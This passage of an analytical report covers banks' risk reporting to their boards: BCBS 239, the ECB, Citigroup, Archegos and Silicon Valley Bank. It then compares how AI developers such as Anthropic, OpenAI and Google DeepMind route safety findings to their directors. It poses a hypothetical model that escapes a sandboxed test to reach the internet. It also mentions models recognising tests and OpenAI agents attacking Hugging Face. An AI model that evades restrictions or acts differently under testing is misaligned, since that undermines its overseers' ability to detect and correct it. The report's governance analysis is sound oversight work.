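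The results of the 2026 SREP, published on 19 November, covered 108 banks. Poor data quality, weak IT architecture and too much reliance on manual processes were still hindering risk management, according to a Dow Jones report (Bentzien, *EZB*). The ECB imposed new qualitative measures on 78 banks, ordering them to change how they work, Reuters reported (Becker 2026, *EZB*). Internal governance accounted for 24 percent of these measures, and risk data and risk reporting were among the main targets. The ECB again threatened enforcement against banks that did not fix serious faults.

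The number of new measures fell by about half compared with 2025, but this is not good evidence that reporting had improved. Supervisors may have found fewer faults, or they may have left smaller ones alone, since the ECB said it was giving priority to material weaknesses and serious concerns. Risk data also remained among the weaknesses the ECB named.

The ECB sets a Pillar 2 capital requirement for each bank. The part that banks must meet with the highest-quality capital remains at an average of 1.2 percent of risk-weighted assets, according to *Τα 6 μέτωπα που ανοίγει ο SSM*, a Greek press report from newmoney. The ECB has revised its method to link the requirement more directly to each bank's own risks. Because the requirement covers all those risks together, the average does not show whether any bank must hold more capital for poor risk reporting.

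The ECB published its *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026) on the same day as the SREP results. In the announcement, the ECB (2026) emphasized financial and operational resilience, which were also the two themes of the previous year's priorities.

### Citigroup

American regulators have gone further with Citigroup, the bank whose directors received an incomplete total for subprime exposure in 2007. In October 2020 the OCC fined its main banking subsidiary $400 million and ordered it to repair its risk management, data governance and internal controls. The Federal Reserve issued a separate order to the parent company. Both were consent orders, which a bank accepts without a trial and must follow until the regulator ends them. The OCC also required the bank to get its agreement before any significant acquisition, a restriction much like the one in paragraph 81 of BCBS 239.

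Two months earlier, in August 2020, Citigroup had mistakenly sent about $900 million to lenders of Revlon, a cosmetics company. Portfolio's *Hat év vesszőfutásának vethet véget a Citigroup* (2026), a Hungarian press report, traces the regulators' action to this payment. The mistake may have made the case more urgent, but the OCC's announcement referred to long-standing failures in risk management and data governance.

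In July 2024 the OCC fined the bank another $75 million for falling behind on the required fixes, and the Federal Reserve added $60.6 million, citing too little progress on data quality. The OCC also amended its order to require the bank to show that it was devoting enough resources to the work. It withdrew the amendment in December 2025, but the original order is still in force.

By October 2026 Citigroup planned to give the OCC and the Federal Reserve a full internal audit of its work on their orders, either by the end of the year or in the first quarter of 2027, according to Bautzer and Anand's Reuters report, *Citi souhaite résoudre rapidement ses contraintes réglementaires aux États-Unis*. Jane Fraser, the chief executive, said the bank had done about 90 percent of what the orders required. That is the bank's own estimate, and the banks' earlier forecasts about BCBS 239 were far too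 optimistic. The orders can end only if both regulators agree, which includes a vote by the Federal Reserve's Board. The headline of PYMNTS's *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (2026) connects the end of the orders with faster growth.

One of the last obstacles was data lineage. In the summer of 2026, Citigroup's internal auditors rejected a version of the material meant to show that the bank could trace combined accounts back to their origin, Portfolio reported. The rejection caused a short delay, but it is a good sign for the third line of defence, since the auditors refused to approve the material although the bank was under pressure to finish. It also shows how hard lineage is, because Citigroup had worked under the orders for almost six years and was still struggling to document where its totals came from.

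Citigroup spent $3.3 billion on its "transformation" in 2025, as Bautzer and Anand found in its filings. The three fines total about $536 million, roughly a sixth of that, so they alone would have been a weak reason to spend so much. The orders are a greater burden because they last. While they are in force, they tie up staff and money, and regulators look much more strictly at any expansion. Mike Mayo, an analyst at Wells Fargo, said that an end to the orders could attract a wider range of investors to Citigroup's shares. Unlike a fine already paid, the orders therefore give the bank a reason to complete the repairs.

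The case supports the view that lasting pressure makes a bank spend money on its data. But Citigroup is only one bank, and nobody knows what it would have spent without the orders. The $3.3 billion went to a general overhaul, of which risk data was only a part, and the six years of work also support the Basel Committee's point about old systems. Lifting the orders would not prove that the data are now sound. Analysts told Reuters that Citigroup's rivals had benefited from looser bank supervision under the current US government, and the same change in policy could make regulators more willing to lift Citigroup's orders.

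### Fines in Europe

No penalty on the ECB's public list is recorded as being for weak internal risk reporting. The list includes fines imposed by the ECB and, at its request, by national authorities. It sorts them under headings such as "Reporting", "Capital requirements" and "Governance". "Reporting" covers what a bank must tell its supervisor, while internal risk reports would fall under "Governance".

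Several governance fines are on the list, but national authorities imposed all of them. The reason lies in the law. The ECB can fine a large bank directly only for breaking EU law that applies without national legislation, including the ECB's own decisions. The rules on governance come from a directive, so each country has its own version of them. To punish a breach, the ECB has to ask the national authority to open a case, as the ECB's *Annual Report on sanctioning activities in the SSM in 2025* (2026) explains. (The SSM, or Single Supervisory Mechanism, is the system in which the ECB and national authorities supervise banks together.)

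The Dutch central bank's €15 million fine on de Volksbank in January 2025 comes closest to a penalty for poor risk reporting. It was one of the two largest fines in the system that year, but it is listed under "Governance", a heading too broad to tell whether risk reports played a part.

The yearly statistics also leave it unclear how often poor risk data led to penalties. The ECB and national authorities imposed 152 penalties in 2025, including fines of about €57 million, the highest total in at least five years. More than half of the penalties concerned internal governance, and about two-thirds of the successful cases in that area dealt with risk management and internal controls. Some of these may have involved poor risk data. Only 10 of the 219 cases that ended in a penalty concerned the large banks that the ECB supervises directly, while 139 concerned individual people, most of whom worked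 at smaller banks. The largest banks, for which the Committee wrote BCBS 239, therefore faced few formal penalties of any kind.

Wrong returns to the supervisor led to fines more visibly. In the first two months of 2026 the ECB imposed these penalties:

| Bank | Fine (€ million) | Area of infringement |
|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan SE | 12.18, in two parts | Reporting |
| BofA Securities Europe | 6.20 | Reporting |
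| Nordea Finance Finland | 2.26 | Large exposures and reporting |

Supervisors can punish a wrong return more easily than a poor internal report. The rules on returns apply directly across the EU, and a supervisor can show that a figure was incorrect. If the bank in the example had reported its exposure to the construction company to the ECB as €580 million, a supervisor could prove the breach by showing that the true figure was €950 million. To fine the bank for its report to the board, an authority would have to show that the controls behind the report fell short of a national rule on sound governance, which is much more open to dispute. A bank may therefore take more care over the return than over the board's report, although both come from the same records. Fines for wrong returns may still improve the board's reports if the bank corrects the shared records and not only the return.

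The ECB can also penalize missed deadlines with a periodic penalty payment, which grows with each day that a bank fails to carry out a binding decision. In November 2025 it announced such a penalty against ABANCA, a Spanish bank that had been late in assessing how climate and environmental risks affected it. ABANCA had to pay less than €200,000, but EU law allows up to 5 percent of a bank's average daily turnover for each day of delay, for at most six months. A bank with a turnover of €10 billion a year could owe almost €1.4 million a day, or about €250 million over six months.

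ABANCA's case concerned an internal task, and risk reporting requires the same kind of work. The ECB could treat risk data the same way by giving a bank a binding decision that set a precise task and a deadline, such as connecting a named register to the group's risk system by 30 June. Inspectors would then only have to check whether the bank had done the work on time.

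## Whether better reports lead to better decisions

Supervisors press banks to repair their risk data because they expect the repairs to prevent losses. That expectation depends on better data giving directors a truer picture of the bank's risks, and on that picture changing what the bank does. Either assumption can be wrong. In the example of the construction company, the directors might never learn that the client owes €950 million, or they might learn it and keep lending because the client is profitable.

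The losses of 2007 and 2008 cannot show whether better reports would have led to better decisions, because UBS and Citigroup had both poor reports and leaders who trusted AAA ratings. Later events give better evidence. The pandemic tested how fast banks could produce figures, and at Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank, investigators traced specific warnings from the staff who produced them to the people who could act.

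### The pandemic

When the pandemic reached Europe and America in early 2020, many companies lost most of their income within weeks, and directors and supervisors wanted figures that no regular report contained, such as a bank's total lending to airlines and hotels. Principle 6, on adaptability, covers such requests. The Basel Committee found that these tailored requests, which were more frequent than usual, strained banks' IT systems. Some banks had to redesign or simplify internal processes to cope.

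The strain also led several banks to start automating their critical reports, and some now regularly ask the people who use risk data what is missing. Banks found fire drills useful for seeing where their plans broke down. They had been working on BCBS 239 for about seven years by then, so a real emergency seems to have exposed faults that the compliance programmes had missed or left for later.

The pandemic provides much less evidence about decisions. The Committee did not publish how long banks took to answer urgent requests, or whether the faster ones lost less money. Governments also supported businesses and households on a huge scale, which kept loan losses down at banks with good and bad data alike.

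When markets fell in March 2020, the hedge fund Malachite Capital Management defaulted and Credit Suisse lost $214 million, far more than the bank had estimated it could lose. Its internal auditors found that staff had given too little attention to early warnings, including breached limits, and that fragmented, manual procedures had slowed the response. The board demanded an investigation. Executives of the investment bank then set up a Counterparty Oversight Committee to review clients whose risks were large relative to the revenue they brought in. Six months after the committee first met, the bank lost about $5.5 billion on a client discussed at that meeting.

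### Credit Suisse and Archegos

The client was Archegos Capital Management, a firm that managed the wealth of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Archegos bet heavily on a few companies' shares, mostly through swaps. Under its swaps with Credit Suisse, the bank paid Archegos any gain on a share, and Archegos paid the bank any loss. The bank could offset the price risk by holding the shares itself, so its main danger was that the shares would fall and Archegos would be unable to pay.

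The bank took a deposit called initial margin to protect itself. In 2019 it agreed to cut this from an average of 20 percent of a new swap's value to 7.5 percent. The deposit also stayed fixed in dollars while the shares rose. On a $100 million position, the bank would hold $7.5 million. If the shares doubled, that deposit would have to cover a $200 million position, and a 10 percent fall would cost $20 million.

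After the loss, the bank's board appointed a special committee of four directors to review the relationship and hired the law firm Paul, Weiss, which conducted more than 80 interviews and collected over 10 million documents and other data. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021) presents the results. A law firm may be inclined to spare the directors who hired it, but according to the Risk.net article *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse’s Archegos mess*, British and American regulators were later just as critical of how the bank ran this business.

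The bank measured its risk from Archegos in two main ways. Potential exposure estimated the most it could lose if the client defaulted, leaving out the least likely 5 percent of outcomes, and had a limit of $20 million. Scenario exposure estimated the loss in a prescribed market fall, and had a limit of $250 million. The bank's exposure to Archegos exceeded both limits for most of the year before the default.

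| Date | What the figures showed | Who saw them | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure more than ten times its limit | Risk staff in the business unit and independent credit risk managers | Credit risk managers asked whether the business was comfortable with the margin, and it said yes |
| July 2020 | Scenario exposure of $828 million | The same people | They discussed higher margins but never introduced them |
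| September 2020 | Scenario exposure still over the limit under a milder scenario | The Counterparty Oversight Committee | It asked to hear of any changes and set no deadline |
| January and February 2021 | Higher borrowing and more concentrated holdings, which led to a lower credit rating | Credit risk managers and the investment bank's chief risk officer | They raised both limits, to $50 million and $500 million |
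| 8 March 2021 | Positions of $20 billion, four times those of the next-largest client | The Counterparty Oversight Committee | It decided to ask for $250 million if Archegos did not soon accept new margin rules |
| 24 March 2021 | A margin call of about $2.7 billion due the next day | The group's chief risk officer and the head of the investment bank, who could not recall hearing of Archegos before | They learned that Archegos could not pay |

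The business side proposed the milder scenario in September, arguing that the usual test, "Severe Equity Crash", was too harsh for a client who held shares in large companies. The credit risk managers agreed to use "Bad Week" instead.

The directors did not get a true picture. Archegos appeared in the board's papers once, in December 2020, among many other clients on page 47 of the appendices to a risk report, and the minutes record no discussion of it. Below the board, 45 sets of papers for risk committees mentioned Archegos during 2020 and 2021, but the minutes of only eight meetings refer to it, each time briefly and with assurances that staff had the risk under control. A rule that any limit broken for more than a month must go to the board's own risk committee would have put Archegos on that committee's agenda by the summer of 2020.

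The risk committees made matters worse by working with figures four to six weeks old. On 7 January 2021, one committee reviewed Archegos using data from the end of November. The client's scenario exposure rose from $345 million to $1.46 billion between December and January, so a month-old report could miss a fourfold increase. Staff also distrusted the potential exposure figures, which had become erratic after the bank changed how it calculated them in January 2020. When a breach occurred, they checked the model before they worried about the client.

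But the Credit Suisse executives who met on 8 March had the essential figures and still did little. They settled on $250 million in extra margin, less than a fifth of what the bank's own proposal to Archegos would have required. Under the rules that already applied to Archegos's other account at the bank, the extra margin would have been $3 billion. Nobody who attended could recall where the $250 million figure came from, and the bank never collected the money. Instead, between 11 and 19 March, it paid Archegos $2.4 billion in excess margin. It had no legal right to refuse these payments, but it could have demanded more initial margin at three days' notice. Staff called this a "nuclear" option because they feared losing the client.

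The bank earned $17.4 million in revenue from Archegos in 2020 and eventually lost more than 300 times as much. The lawyers concluded that the bank's data, despite their weaknesses, had been "unquestionably sufficient" to show that it needed to act. They declined to guess whether earlier action would have reduced the loss. No one can know what the directors would have done with a clear report, but their response to the much smaller Malachite loss suggests they would have asked questions.

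### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which lent to and took deposits from technology companies and their investors, failed on 10 March 2023. It was not a G-SIB, so the Basel Committee had not written the Principles for it, but it had the same kinds of limits, stress tests and board committees. Much of what is known about its reporting comes from the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the review that the bank's supervisor published in April 2023. (SVBFG was the parent company.)

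Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. A ten-year bond bought for $100 million and paying 1.5 percent a year would be worth about $80 million if market rates rose to 4 percent. A bank can wait for full repayment as long as its depositors leave their money in place. According to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, about 94 percent of the deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, so most depositors had reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

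Silicon Valley Bank measured this danger with two figures. Economic value of equity was an estimate of what the bank's assets would be worth, minus its debts, if interest rates moved. Net interest income was an estimate of how much the bank would earn from interest over the next year. In the bond example, a rise in rates would immediately cut economic value of equity but hardly affect net interest income, because the bond would keep paying the same interest.

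The bank broke its limits on economic value on and off from 2017, and for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022. Staff reported these breaches to the board's risk committee, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew of them. The risk appetite the board had approved limited only net interest income, and only for a gradual fall in rates. The directors had chosen a measure that did not cover the risk that mattered most, and a better database would not have helped. Paragraph 64 of BCBS 239 makes the board responsible for asking for the right information.

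Managers responded to the breaches by changing the calculation. In April 2022, on the basis of a consultant's study and their own analysis, they assumed that depositors would leave their money in the bank for longer. This made the deposits look like a better match for the long-term bonds and lowered the reported risk without the bank selling any bonds. In March and July 2022, they also removed hedges that would have protected the bank's income against rising interest rates, because they were more worried about falling rates.

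Managers also loosened the bank's internal liquidity stress test. From July 2022 the bank had to hold enough liquid assets to survive 30 days of withdrawals in that test. At the end of August it was about $18 billion short. In October managers changed two assumptions, which together cut the requirement by about $13 billion. The reviewers could not establish why managers made the changes, but they noted that the changes coincided with severe shortfalls.

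According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the same review, managers did not properly alert the board to the liquidity problems until November 2022. The following months are the closest this case comes to testing whether more accurate information changes decisions. Management presented ways to restructure the balance sheet, borrowed more from the Federal Home Loan Banks, which lend to other banks against collateral, and began to arrange further sources of cash. But the board papers for January and February 2023 show no growing interest in the restructuring that the bank announced on 8 March, when it had sold $21 billion of bonds at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion. The next day depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. The bank expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on 10 March, when the state regulator closed it.

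Four months is a short time to judge a board, and by November the bonds had already lost much of their value. The same information would have been more useful in 2021, when the bank could still have bought shorter-term bonds or kept its hedges. Executives had little reason to do either, because their pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, not on risk.

Supervisors, who had no bonuses at stake, were also slow to act. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, an internal Federal Reserve report recorded Silicon Valley Bank's breach of its economic value limit in late 2021. Examiners saw the breaches in three successive annual examinations but issued no formal finding on interest rate risk until November 2022. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action, and the bank failed before they delivered it. The Federal Reserve's reviewers blamed,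 among other things, a habit of collecting more evidence and seeking consensus, and examiners who let strong profits outweigh weak controls. This admission is more credible because the reviewers were judging their own institution. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reached a compatible view of the bank itself, blaming managers for pursuing growth without the controls to match.

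Poor data played some part. The bank's internal auditors found incorrect inputs in its interest rate models as early as December 2020, and in 2022 those models predicted rising income while income was falling. But the measure of economic value, calculated with the original assumptions, had correctly indicated the risk for years.

### Statistical studies

No published study appears to isolate the effect of BCBS 239. Doing so would be hard because the Principles apply mainly to about thirty banks, which all received them at the same time and had to meet higher capital requirements in the same years. Even if supervisors published each bank's grades, and banks with a 4 on timeliness had lost less in March 2020 than banks with a 2, the reason might be better management rather than better reports. The Financial Stability Board's March 2021 evaluation of the reforms for banks that are too big to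 fail identified gaps in risk data, as the Basel Committee noted, but that finding does not show whether better data leads to better decisions.

Research on related questions is more encouraging. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) studied large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. It used public filings to build an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk managers were. The index covered, for example, whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among its best-paid executives, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better profits and share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a higher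 score in one year went with lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

The index measures the standing of the people who deliver bad news, not the quality of their data. That focus fits the Archegos case, in which a junior credit analyst raised concerns and more senior colleagues did not press them. But a cautious board may both appoint a powerful chief risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the board's caution would be mistaken for the officer's influence. Statistical controls can account for constant differences between banks, but not for a change in a board's attitude.

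Nicola Pierri and Yannick Timmer studied technology in banking during the 2008 crisis, using data on the computer equipment in US banks' branches before the crisis. A bank one standard deviation above the average in its use of technology had about 10 percent fewer non-performing loans when the crisis came, for example about 2.7 percent of its loans instead of 3 percent. The banks with more technology had also granted mortgages that performed better, which suggests that the benefit arose when staff decided on individual loans. The study therefore supports spending on IT, but it does not show that directors with better reports make better decisions.

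### The case that the Principles helped

Banks can improve their reporting while still scoring low on compliance. A bank that can find nine-tenths of its exposure to a client in two days is much better off than one that needs three weeks, even if neither earns a 4. Supervisors reported that some banks had cut the number of their systems, brought subsidiaries' systems into line with the group's, and built displays that show managers where data are faulty. Most grades were higher in 2022 than in 2017.

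The Archegos case can count in the Principles' favour. Unlike UBS in 2007, Credit Suisse in 2021 knew its exposure to one client, which shares were involved, how the exposure compared with those to other clients, and how far the client had exceeded its limits. Its senior business managers received this information every week. It is uncertain whether BCBS 239 is the reason, since banks had client limits long before 2013.

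Official inquiries also give a biased sample. Investigators study banks that lost billions, so they mostly find warnings that people ignored. If a risk report had led a bank to reduce its dealings with Archegos in 2020, there would have been no inquiry into it. Archegos told Credit Suisse that its other banks demanded higher margins and adjusted them as prices changed, though Archegos was not a reliable source. Credit Suisse lost far more than its Wall Street competitors, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos*. Some of those competitors may have had better reports, or may have been less afraid of offending the client.

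Good records also make it harder to escape blame. The lawyers could establish who received which figure on which day, and the bank punished 23 people, removed nine executives and recovered about $70 million in pay. Managers have a stronger reason to act on information if they know a report will show that they received it.

### The case that they produced paperwork

But Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank both had plenty of reports. Senior staff at Credit Suisse told the lawyers they received so much data that they struggled to digest it. The Counterparty Oversight Committee may even have done harm, because its members took their discussion of Archegos as a sign that somebody was dealing with it. At Silicon Valley Bank, directors and managers often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise. The bank spent a year on a programme to meet the stricter rules for large banks, and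 used consultants to identify the gaps and plan the fixes. Nobody there noticed that the programme was ineffective until supervisors began to find faults in late 2021.

A more serious objection is that a limit gives managers a reason to change the measurement. Credit Suisse switched to a milder scenario and then doubled the limit. Silicon Valley Bank assumed more loyal depositors. An accurate report of the new figures would have shown less risk even though neither bank was safer, and an examiner who checked only whether the report matched the database would have found nothing wrong. BCBS 239 expects banks to explain how they reach their estimates, but it does not require a report to show the old figure next to the new one whenever the method or the limit changes. If it had, Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee would have seen in April 2022 that the improvement came from the new assumption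 about depositors.

On balance, the two cases are stronger evidence against relying on reports alone than against the Principles. Credit Suisse's measurements were good enough to act on, but it had no rule that forced a decision. After the loss, it capped its exposure to each client, set minimum margins and imposed strict time limits for ending a breach. Under such rules, staff who want to keep a client over its limit must ask for an exception, which a named person approves or refuses. BCBS 239 requires banks to report breaches but sets no deadline for ending them.

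## How safety findings reach the leaders of AI developers today

Bank directors have a common standard for the reports they read, but AI developers mostly write their own rules for telling directors about dangerous models, and the law adds only a few duties.

Suppose testers give an unreleased model a programming task on a computer that should have no internet connection, and in 4 of 200 runs the model finds a way online. No one is harmed. The safety team must work out whether the test was badly set up or the model tends to evade restrictions, then send its written view to someone who can stop the release. Meanwhile, other employees may already be using the model for their own work.

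### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, builds the process around a Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers all the models Anthropic has released and the riskier ones that only its employees use. Company experts write the draft. They must describe the test results and safeguards, assess the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify it. They then ask colleagues to look for gaps and weak methods.

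The draft and the colleagues' comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees that elects most of Anthropic's directors. In the example, a tester who thought the draft played down the four runs could write that in a comment, and the directors would receive it. BCBS 239 does not require banks to send colleagues' comments on a risk report to the board.

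Directors normally learn of the decision after the two executives have made it. They must approve the Risk Report only if "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose much the same risk. The Trust must approve the report too. The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role. The executives who relied on it would probably judge first, although the directors could disagree after reading the report.

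A finding could be almost seven months old when it appears in a Risk Report. Each report describes the position on a date up to 30 days before publication, and the next one may follow six months later. If the testers found the four runs the day after that date, the result would not appear until the next report.

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner in some cases, for example within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated AI research, than any it has analysed publicly. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend.) The 30 days run from the determination, not from the test. The policy's steps for approving a Risk Report and sending it to the board do not expressly apply to these analyses. The Trust receives regular briefings on test results and safeguards, but the policy sets no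 interval for them.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives an idea of how much directors have to read. The executive summary takes about four pages, while the section on misaligned models starts on page 17 and continues past page 80. That section divides its argument into numbered claims, each with a degree of confidence. One claim is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that affects its behaviour generally and that staff have not noticed. A list of limitations follows, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. The report also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, which is not an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

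Employees are a further check because many of them can read the final report. At least 200 must receive it without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. The tester in the example could see whether the report included the four runs.

Staff can also report possible breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, whether or not they proved correct, and must be told promptly of any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. This channel is for breaches of the policy, so it might not cover a tester's concern that colleagues followed every step but reached the wrong conclusion. Anthropic lists two other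 channels that would fit better, an emergency alert system for incidents and a general forum for safety concerns.

Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, calls the first condition a very high bar. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, probably because of automated research. Since April the Trust has also been able to request a review, and it must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the directors may finish their discussion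 before the comments arrive.

Anthropic's board, the board's safety and risk committee, and the trustees have different powers. The committee's two members are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). Under the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which does not mention the committee, Risk Reports go to the whole board. The trustees hold no shares in Anthropic, as Anthropic (2026) noted when it appointed Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 crisis.

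A trustee who objects to a Risk Report cannot normally block it. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors but cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the share filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thought the Trust looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

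### OpenAI

At OpenAI, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. The committee, created in May 2024, can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, according to OpenAI (2025). Anthropic's policy usually gives its board less power, because the directors receive a decision that two executives have already made.

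The committee can use its power only if somebody tells it about the problem, and OpenAI has published less about how that happens. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes how the company meets the laws of California and the European Union. It requires a written justification for accepting a model's risks, including conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. If the justification in the example was that the model could not reach the internet, the four runs would undermine it. Staff would then have a good reason to reconsider the decision, but the framework does not require them to send the justification to the committee.

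The framework takes a similar approach to incidents. OpenAI may learn of one from automatic monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then judge how serious it is, notify the "appropriate internal teams", look for the cause and decide whether the law requires a report to the authorities. The framework does not mention directors in these steps, so they might not hear about a model that has escaped its restrictions, for example. It does require staff to present material changes in the framework itself to the directors on the Safety and Security Committee.

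OpenAI added more reviews after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model needs a safety review to move from research to use by employees, and from there to release to customers. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. The word "may" leaves open whether a disputed result has to go to either body.

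These procedures are still changing. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework*. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document a model's safety before continuing any major training run that teaches the model by rewarding good results. Ideally, the document would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing the framework for it. If the committee received the safety case, it could look for the four runs in one document.

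OpenAI's directors also have a legal duty to consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The duty is one of 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in return for allowing the company to restructure. It affects how directors weigh safety findings, but it does not ensure that findings reach them.

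### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, relies on internal councils. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets alert thresholds, which are test results that show a model may be close to a dangerous level of capability. When a model reaches a threshold, staff write a response plan, and a council such as the AGI Safety Council reviews and approves it. If the model has reached the dangerous level, Google DeepMind can make it generally available only after such a council has judged the safety case adequate.

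The councils can stop a release, but they belong to the company whose product they are judging. The framework includes no separate step for the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, though they may well receive reports on AI safety through Alphabet's ordinary risk management, as they would on any other serious business risk.

### What the law requires inside the company

Most AI laws deal with what a developer publishes or tells the government, and only a few rules cover what its own directors must be told.

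| Rule | Inside the company | To the authorities |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Named people must oversee, manage, monitor and audit the most serious risks | Reports on models and serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | Safety staff can report dangers anonymously, and officers and directors see these reports every quarter | Critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
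| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The developer must describe its internal governance in a published framework | Incidents within 72 hours |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a bank's three lines of defence. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety and security chapter promise to make particular managers responsible for the risks of their models, and to appoint somebody to monitor those risks who does not also run research or product development. Internal auditors or similar staff must check the process and report to the board, one of its committees or another independent body.

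OpenAI gave the European oversight role to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. These directors depend on their American colleagues for information, much as a bank's head office depends on a foreign subsidiary. If the testers in the example worked in San Francisco, the Irish directors could not object to the four runs until someone there told them about the runs.

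California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, contains the clearest duty to inform directors. Large developers must have an anonymous channel for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it to report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation. It must also share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director the employee has accused.

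This duty covers employees' complaints but not test results. If the testers in the example used the channel, the directors would hear of the four runs within about three months. If they trusted the safety team to deal with it, the act would not require anyone to tell the directors. A developer must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, so the state could in principle learn of a risk before the company's board.

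SB 53 also requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the act, but the companies have made their more detailed promises about directors in other documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how the company decides on releases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary, and separate compliance frameworks cover SB 53. If Anthropic failed to send a Risk Report to its board, it would break its own policy but perhaps not California law.

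In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relayed Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its policy and has no binding provisions on models that only employees use. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, answered Calvin's criticisms of the company by listing decisions it had made for safety, including delaying a model called Mythos. thezvi agreed that Anthropic had given up a lot by making these decisions. They are evidence of the company's intentions, but they do not make its internal reporting rules enforceable.

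Like the Californian law, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to publish a framework, but it gives them only 72 hours to report an incident to the state. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. If the audits cover internal reporting, an auditor could compare what staff found with what directors received. A federal law could replace some of these state rules. A draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in autumn 2026 would have overridden much state law, according to thezvi.

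On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI had already had a committee for more than two years, and Anthropic described its own in its share filing four weeks later, so the promise of a committee may matter more for the other signatories. The promise of an auditor may matter more than the promise of a committee, since a committee can exist without receiving much information.

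### Who was told, and when

The best-known dispute about what an AI developer's board knew began on 17 November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

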